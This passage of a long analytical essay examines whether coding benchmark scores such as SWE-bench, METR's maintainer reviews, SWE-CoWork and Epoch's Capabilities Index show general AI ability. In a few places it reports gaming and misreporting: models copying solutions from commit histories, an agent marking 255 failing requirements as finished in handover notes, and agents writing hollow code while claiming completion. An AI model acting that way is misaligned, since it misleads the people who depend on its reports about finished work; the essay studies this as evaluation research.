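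A 2024 study cited by Ganhotra gives some idea of how large the effect can be. On two older benchmarks of short programming exercises, models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32 to 62.5%. Memory may not fully explain these gaps, because exercises that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*. The tasks are larger than Verified's, and devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified* reports an average of 107 changed lines across 4.1 files. Some of the code is proprietary, and some is under licences that Pro's makers hoped would keep it out of training data. Like Verified, Pro uses hidden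 tests from the projects themselves for grading. OpenAI's checks for memorised answers found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after making it. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

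Many of the faults were familiar: tests that were too strict, and instructions that left out a requirement or were misleading. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named inadequate checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

Here too the best score is higher than it should be. A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 69 of the broken tasks, so they probably don't explain all of these passes.

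The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of every change. Epoch AI deletes the later part of that record before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

The obvious remedy would be to rescore every model on only the sound tasks. Ganhotra points out that outsiders cannot do this from OpenAI's audits because the company did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Anthropic still reported a SWE-bench Pro score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

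### Which way the errors push

Tests that are too strict lower a score, while remembered answers and weak tests raise it. Let T be the percentage of tasks that a model would solve by its own work if all the tests were fair. The reported score S is then

S = T − r + m + w

where r is the percentage of tasks on which a correct solution fails, m the percentage it passes only because it remembered or copied the answer, and w the percentage on which an incomplete fix passes. With invented numbers, if r is 12, m is 3 and w is 1, the score is 8 points too low. If r is 2, m is 10 and w is 3, it is 11 points too high. Nobody has measured all three for any model, so in general one cannot tell whether a score is too high or too low.

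However, r can't be larger than the share of tasks a model fails, because correct solutions that the tests reject still count as failures. When GPT-4o scored 33.2%, unfair tests could have made its score much too low. A score of 96.0% can be at most 4 points too low, but there is no comparable limit on how much of it came from memory.

Memory matters more than unfair tests when inferring general ability from a high score, because a model can rely on memory instead of the abilities a person would need, as a chess program can rely on fast search.

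New tasks that have never been online avoid much of this problem. DeepSWE consists of 113 tasks written from scratch, and Claude Opus 5 scored 68.8% on it, against 96.0% on Verified. The DeepSWE tasks are also longer, so the difference in scores does not measure contamination. New tasks can still have unfair tests. When Anthropic examined Claude Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, it found valid solutions that had failed because the tests suited only one approach.

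*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tries to address both problems. Practising engineers wrote 100 new tasks for 87 projects, and 76 of the tasks remain private. For nearly half the tasks, the grading program also had to classify trial patches correctly, including alternative solutions, lazy ones and deliberate attempts to cheat. The tasks are typically much bigger than those in SWE-bench, with a median of 471 changed lines, and partly finished solutions earn partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 67.3%, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra, at 63.7%, was not statistically significant. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so these scores are lower than they would be on a typical sample of such work. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

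## From passing tests to doing an engineer's job

A patch can pass every test and still be useless to the project. Maintainers reject working patches that are badly written or ignore the project's conventions, because other people will have to read the code and build on it. To test whether a high-scoring model also does software engineering at a human level, engineers have to review its patches, and it has to be given work that nobody has clearly specified in advance.

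### What maintainers would accept

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind in March 2026. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and METR did not tell them which patches were AI-written.

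For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or asked for changes and gave a reason. Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, and used the 31 to check that this was fair. They covered 27 tasks, and the tests had wrongly failed a good patch on only one of those tasks.

The maintainers accepted just 68% of the human patches, although every one had been good enough to merge at the time. Reviewers differ in taste, and METR did not want to hold that against the models. It therefore treated 68% as full marks:

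adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patch on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

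Some rejections were about code quality, such as long-winded code or a disregard for the project's standards. Other patches fixed the issue but broke something else. The most serious group did not solve the issue at all, a failure the tests are supposed to catch. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not do what the issue asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

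METR does not conclude that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The study also covers only three projects, and the maintainers who reviewed the patches could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the old human patches. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

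The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025. The gap between acceptance and test scores may have widened or closed since then, and it is hard to project from the study's data. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level. Among the models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

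### One good patch in several respects

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, used a stricter standard. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers read 15 of the patches and found none that a project could merge without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one did not correctly do the main thing the task asked for. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third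 of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

Each fault is small, and many software projects would not mind some of them. But patches that failed the tests had most of these faults about as often as patches that passed, which matters more for inferring general ability from programming ability. Documentation fell short in 89% of the failing patches and 75% of the passing ones, and formatting in 73% and 75%. Whether a patch's code worked was therefore a poor guide to whether the rest of the job was done, though this is weak evidence because only four patches passed. A possible reason, METR suggests, is that developers train models against automatic scoring, so the models may improve most at whatever a computer can check.

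### FrontierCode and private code

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, is designed to assess whether maintainers would merge a solution. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote detailed grading criteria. A solution that misses any criterion designated as blocking scores zero, while other solutions receive a weighted share of the marks.

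The task instructions are deliberately incomplete. For example, they might mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part. A careful engineer would check there too, and a model that fixes only the reported case loses marks for thoroughness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The same three models scored within seven points of one another on the previous, easier version.

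Cognition decides what the benchmark rewards, and it has a commercial interest in which skills people think coding agents still lack. Outsiders can at least run the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes its own implementation, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. A bigger difficulty in interpreting the scores is that the benchmark may set a higher standard than human engineers meet. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle cases the merged code had missed. An experienced engineer working alone might therefore score well under 100%.

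*FrontierCode 2.0* came out in October, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but these newer models are not necessarily better at this kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. This is only one benchmark, but the result counts against using programming ability as a proxy for general ability.

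Results are similar on code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting a billing system or moving customers to a new one. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so a few unusually hard ones could have lowered the score considerably.

### SWE-CoWork: a simulated software company

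Engineers often have to find out what to build before building it. In *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), an agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues and gets one of 101 assignments, each in a different real codebase. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) describes the set-up. The agent starts with a note of about 200 words. The remaining requirements are scattered through documents and old chats, and an average of six colleagues know some of them. The agent has eight hours to question colleagues, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. On average, the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files, about 90 times as many lines as the typical fix in the original SWE-bench.

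An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. Of the eleven models, two got well ahead of the others:

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given every requirement at the start | about 79% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving (third best) | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Some of the gap between the two columns arises because a model can be fairly good at each part of an assignment and still rarely complete the whole. If an assignment has *n* separate parts and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, its chance of getting them all right is pⁿ. With p = 0.63 and five or six parts, that is between 6 and 10%, close to the two leading models' results.

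But the same arithmetic makes the third row of the table surprising. If p rises to 0.79, the chance of completing an assignment should rise to between 24 and 31%. GPT-6 Astra should then have completed at least 24 assignments, but it still completed eight. Knowing all the requirements helped it pass many more tests, yet nearly every assignment still had something else wrong with it.

The researchers looked for the cause in Claude Opus 5.5's runs. The model sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that the model knew about but had not implemented properly. In its handover notes, it reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them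 (31%) failed their tests.

These results are weaker evidence about real workplaces for two reasons. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues, and real people might answer differently. Also, many of SWE-bench Pro's tasks turned out to be broken, and some of these assignments may likewise have a test that no reasonable solution would pass. One such test is enough to fail an assignment however much the agent knows, which is also consistent with the third row.

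A test by the payments company Stripe found the same pattern on smaller jobs. Coding agents connecting software to Stripe's payment system scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check, according to *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026). A run that passes most of the checks could easily still lack an essential part of the payment process.

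SWE-CoWork's scores may soon be out of date. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), which simulates office workdays outside programming, 13 of 18 models solved fewer than 20% of the simulated days, but Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6%.

### Whether AI makes engineers faster

A patch that needs half an hour of repairs might still save an engineer time. METR tested this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 40% longer, so a slowdown was likely but its size was uncertain.

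The trial compared developers working with and without AI, so it did not test whether AI could replace them. Still, a system that could do these developers' jobs should have saved them a good deal of time. METR took the 18 tasks for its August 2025 comparison from two of the same projects, and it thinks the repair work partly explains the slowdown.

That result is now out of date, and METR has struggled to replace it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe problems with a second trial that began in August 2025. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helped those developers most, the trial would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it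 hard to measure their time on any one task. Becker and colleagues think it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but call their data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against posts that present the update as proof of an 18% gain.

METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two models, it does not show how either group would have done without AI. The task was also one that could be scored by timing the program.

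METR has also studied a whole company, and found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

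Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide a much larger set of data from ordinary companies, covering 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both simple assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully translate into more software. With agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Human code needs review too, but the extra revisions count against the agents and suggest that the problem METR's maintainers saw in 2025 patches persisted in everyday use.

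### Missing ability or missing context?

Much of this may be because the models haven't been told what the project wants, not because they lack ability. A newcomer's first patch to scikit-learn also comes back with comments, and that doesn't mean the newcomer cannot program.

Written issues leave a lot out. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) counts an average of 4.5 unstated requirements per task that a solution depends on. Models also do very well when there are no existing conventions to work out. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), they build programs from scratch. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed every hidden test on 15 of the 17 tasks and at least 96% on the other two. Cognition also says that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications. In *SWE-DIVE* (2026), where a simulated user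 gives the instructions, agents broke more working code when the user's requirements were loose or kept changing, though that test has only 11 tasks.

The reply fits METR's maintainer study fairly well. The models there had one attempt and standard instructions, and a sentence of guidance might prevent complaints about style. It fits the August 2025 comparison less well. METR read all 18 issues, found them clear, and pointed out that the two projects hold all their discussions in public, so no solution depended on private information.

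SWE-CoWork is the most direct test because the researchers supplied the missing context and measured its effect. Test scores rose by about 16 points, but the agents completed no more assignments. Unless faulty tests are to blame, better instructions would not have been enough. Missing context also can't explain why an agent reports unfinished work as finished. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in *AgentSWE*, where they asked coding agents to build other agents to a user's requirements. The agents often fitted their work to the examples they could see, wrote code that looked complete but did little, and claimed without evidence that they had finished.

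It also matters where the missing information is. Nobody could have known the function name that the pylint-4551 tests required, so failing for that reason doesn't count against the model. But if the answer is in the codebase, or a colleague will give it when asked, finding it is part of the engineer's job. A model that can't do this reliably lacks an ability that the job requires, even if it writes excellent code once someone has found the answer for it.

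None of this shows that the models are worse than people would be under the same conditions. METR's human patches had already been through review, so they are a poor guide to how a person's first draft would fare, and SWE-CoWork did not test any people in the agent's role. That comparison matters because agents can seem to do poorly and still do better than people. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), 54 professionals did the same simulated office work as the agents, outside programming. The best agent succeeded in all three attempts on only half of the tasks, but the average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, where the two were about level.

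So an 8% completion rate could be below human level, or engineers might do no better if they had to write 3,000 lines in eight hours. But inferring human-level engineering from a benchmark score requires evidence that the models match engineers at the whole job, and a 96% score on small, well-described repairs does not provide it.

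## Why benchmark scores rise together: the Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models that score well on programming benchmarks usually also score well on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, for example, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks, and such tables were already common. This tendency for scores to rise together is the best statistical support for inferring general ability from programming ability. Epoch AI has measured it in detail with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model.

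### How the index works

Epoch AI notes that a benchmark usually stops being useful within one to three years, because the best models all get close to full marks. Models from different years have therefore often taken different tests. To compare them, Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The results of models that have taken both an older and a newer benchmark show how much harder the newer one is. Epoch AI's *Overview* calls this stitching the benchmarks together. Epoch's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its safety researchers co-wrote.

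Each model gets one number for its capability, much like a chess player's rating, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty. The formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, is

predicted score = σ(α[C − D])

- C is the model's capability, which is its index value.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
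- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

In an invented example, a programming benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and a law exam has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2. For a model with a capability of 160, the formula predicts σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1), or 73%, in programming and σ(0.2 × −5) = σ(−1), or 27%, in law. If we know only that a model scored 73% in programming, we can use the formula to infer that its capability is about 160 and that it should score about 27% in law. The index therefore depends on the assumption that a programming score can predict scores in other fields. If real models with that programming score got anything from 5% to 60% in law, the formula would fit badly, and one number per model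 would not be enough to predict its scores.

The slopes of real benchmarks vary widely. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But the predicted score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together, without using any information about a model's release date, developer or computing power. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the result to an IQ test, since the aim is to capture a broad ability useful for many tasks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

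Epoch estimates all index values together, so new results can change the values of older models. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported index values of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, they were 162.5 and 161.7. Index values should therefore be cited with a date, and also with a margin of error. In the September data, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, which covers almost all of the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro.

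### How closely the benchmarks agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written by Greg Burnham after the Gemini 3 release, reports that the scores the index predicts match the real ones very well. Part of this match is easy to achieve because the formula also uses each benchmark's difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a practice version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Almost any model would do worse on FrontierMath, so predicting that gap correctly shows little about how models differ.

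Correlations between benchmarks are more informative here because they depend only on how the models compare. Epoch uses rank correlation, a measure named after the same Charles Spearman who studied schoolchildren's marks in 1904. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. Suppose five models take a programming test and a mathematics test. The best programmer comes third in mathematics, the models ranked second and third in programming each move up one place, and the other two stay where they are. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

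Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, about the same as in this example. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Another passage on Epoch's page swaps these two figures, but Epoch also describes the correlations as "nearly as high" across categories as within them, so the same-category figure must be the higher one.) A benchmark predicts how models will rank in another field almost as well as in its own. This is good evidence for the correlation claim, that models which program better also do better elsewhere.

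Some of the individual correlations are unreliable, since Epoch required each pair of benchmarks to have only five models in common. With five models, about 12% of random orderings would give a correlation of 0.7 or more. Chance is much less likely to produce a high median across so many pairs.

### The main component and the Claude component

Principal component analysis is a way to find out how many separate dimensions a table of scores has. It first calculates the main component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. Each later component is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, until none are left. Variance is a standard measure of how much scores differ. The main component would account for all of it if every benchmark measured the same thing, but it would be spread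 over many components if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

Burnham applied this to the scores behind the index, which then covered 39 benchmarks. The main component accounted for about half the variance, roughly as much as the general factor does in human intelligence tests. All the weights were positive and fairly similar. They included 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for the programming benchmark Aider polyglot, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. The programming benchmarks thus fit the general pattern much as the others did.

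If the main component accounts for half the variance of a benchmark, the remaining spread is √0.5, or 71%, of the original. Knowing a model's general capability would then make the typical error in guessing its score on that benchmark only 29% smaller than if you guessed the average. Burnham also had to estimate many missing scores from the closest matches in the data, which could make the models look more alike in their strengths and weaknesses than they are.

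Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and just barely. It had positive weights for benchmarks where a model works as an agent, such as by operating a computer or doing jobs in a simulated company, and negative weights for tests of vision and the hardest part of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

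### Separate indexes for software and mathematics

Epoch AI also calculates the index for single fields, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from its software or mathematics scores alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere.

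Claude models tend to be stronger in software than in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude had a software index above their general index. Their mathematics index was usually below their general index, though the difference was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. These are the values from autumn 2026, when it led the general index, as given by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*:

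| Model | General index | Software index | Mathematics index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | not given |

The model that was better at programming was therefore weaker overall. However, a three-point lead is small relative to the general index's margins of error, so the consistent pattern across several generations of Claude is better evidence than this one comparison.

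On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 167 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 170 would be expected to score 57%, while a model six points lower, at 164, would score 43%. Predicting GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score on such a test from its software index would therefore give a result about 15 percentage points too low. But according to Epoch AI, the top of the general index has been rising by 14 points a year, so six points is only about five months of progress. The leading models have different strengths, but those differences are small compared with how much they have all improved.

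These indexes cannot show whether software ability has improved faster than mathematical ability. Epoch scales each one so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which forces them to rise at about the same pace. The general index also does not cover every field. It contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to make a cybersecurity version.

### One ability, or many that developers pay for

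Burnham offers two explanations for why a single dimension captures so much. In his "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In his "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities at once.

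An AI system trained on one task may or may not be good at others. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go. But early language models trained only to predict the next word in ordinary web text outdid specialised systems at many language tasks.

An invented example shows why correlations cannot separate the two explanations. Suppose developers put some effort into training a model on code and some into training it on law. In the deep world, all the effort goes into one shared ability, so both scores equal the average of the two efforts. In the contingent world, each score equals the effort put into that subject.

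| Model | Effort on code | Effort on law | Deep world: code, law | Contingent world: code, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| D | 100 | 20 | 60, 60 | 100, 20 |

With only models A, B and C, code and law scores correlate perfectly in both worlds, and adding more models of the same kind would not help us tell the worlds apart. Model D lets us do so because its developer concentrated on code.

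Epoch's September data include a real model somewhat like D. DeepSeek Coder 33B, which its developer specialised for programming, had a general index of 96. Yi-34B, a general-purpose model of nearly the same size with the same November 2023 release date, had 117. This fits the contingent explanation, and Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index despite being very capable in its own field. But these two models are old, come from different companies and differ in other ways, so experiments that change only the training data are a much better test.

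Burnham regards the Claude component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming, and its models became excellent at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for individual industries may be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if one ability carried over to everything. But training on this data might also help with other tasks. The smaller mathematics gap in later Claude models fits both explanations, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly or the models may have improved in general.

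He suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not seen in training, and checking whether the results follow the general pattern. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the training data contained. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

A programming score would still be informative in the contingent world, because a company that can afford to train a model to program very well has probably also paid to make it good at mathematics and writing. But the score would be evidence about the company's spending, and would reveal little about abilities that no developer has tried to train. Developers also have the least reason to build benchmarks for those abilities, so the index could easily miss them.

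### The effect of release dates and model size

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a high correlation between benchmark scores. Suppose one early model scores 10 in programming and 14 in law, and another scores 14 in programming and 10 in law. Of two later models, one scores 86 in programming and 90 in law, and the other scores 90 in programming and 86 in law. Within each generation, the model that scores higher in programming scores lower in law, but across all four models the correlation between programming and law is 0.99.

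Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Another includes only models released since December 2024, whose order is more likely to vary between tests.

Krakauer measured how much of the pattern is due to time. He took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. The main component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the differences in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he removed this trend, the main component still accounted for 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. So a model that was unusually good for its date on one test tended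 to be unusually good on the others.

This is important evidence for the inference because it shows that the correlation is more than a side effect of steady progress. But the programming test in the set was HumanEval, which consists of short exercises, and only 21% of the models in Krakauer's full data had scores on SWE-bench Verified. His result therefore provides little evidence about repairing real software.

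Model size may explain part of what remains. Krakauer reports that in 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They treated the models much as psychologists treat people, but Kearns objects that people do not come in different sizes the way language models do. Larger models trained on more data predict text better, which improves their results on many tests at once. Similarly, if a school gave the same tests to children aged five to fifteen, reading, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, mostly because the older children are better at all three.

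Kearns tested this on results from a public leaderboard of language models. He built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects several abilities, and those abilities, along with measurement error, determine its scores. The single dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model fitted the data better than the kind Ilić and Gignac had used. It also predicted scores on benchmarks he had left out more accurately than an existing method based on the principal components of the known scores.

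Increasing a model's size improves many abilities together, so in one respect this resembles Burnham's deep world. But it gives less support for inferring general ability from programming scores, because a developer can raise a model's programming score by training it on more code without making it larger. The correlation that size created would then give no reason to expect the model's other scores to rise too.

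Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill) and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In people, fluid reasoning was the ability that best predicted how well beginners learned to program. If Ilić and Gignac are right, a model's good programming score may be a much stronger sign that it has learned a lot than that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

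### Whether the general factor is weakening

A general factor can also change over time. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and repeated his analysis in each, leaving out the graduate-level science test:

| Period | Number of models | Variance in the main component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
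| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that the factor was strongest when every company improved its models mainly by making them larger, and weakened when some began to build models that reason at length before answering. If so, a programming score from 2023 was a better guide to a model's other abilities than a more recent score is.

The fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence because the last period has only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the main component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated, and its share would usually be much higher by chance. Krakauer says there are too few data to confirm a second factor. The fall may also have happened because the newest models were close to full marks on some of the tests. When scores are that close together, chance has more effect on the models'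 ranking, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

His other calculations show less change. When he added the models one at a time in order of release and kept the earlier ones in, the main component always accounted for at least 90% of the variance, and it ended at 93.3%. But that method mixes old and new models, so release dates inflate its result the most.

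Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the main component and correlating what was left. Programming then correlated positively with school arithmetic (0.53) and negatively with graduate-level science (−0.68). He takes the mostly negative correlations that remained, which averaged −0.24, as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general factor. But most of that average results from removing the component. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so removing it was much like subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. The five remainders for a model must then add up to about zero, and if they vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though the correlations between particular pairs of benchmarks may still be meaningful.

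His unadjusted correlations are a more direct warning, because HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The comparison may rest on as few as five models, so it could be a fluke. Still, it shows that a strong general factor can exist alongside almost no correlation between a programming test and one other demanding test.

### What the correlations leave out: people

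All of these results compare AI models with other AI models, and nothing in the data marks a point on the scale as human level. The index predicts scores using only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore describes absolute index values as meaningless by themselves. The scale measures how difficult a benchmark is for AI models, and the same benchmark could be easy for nearly all people or too hard for most experts.

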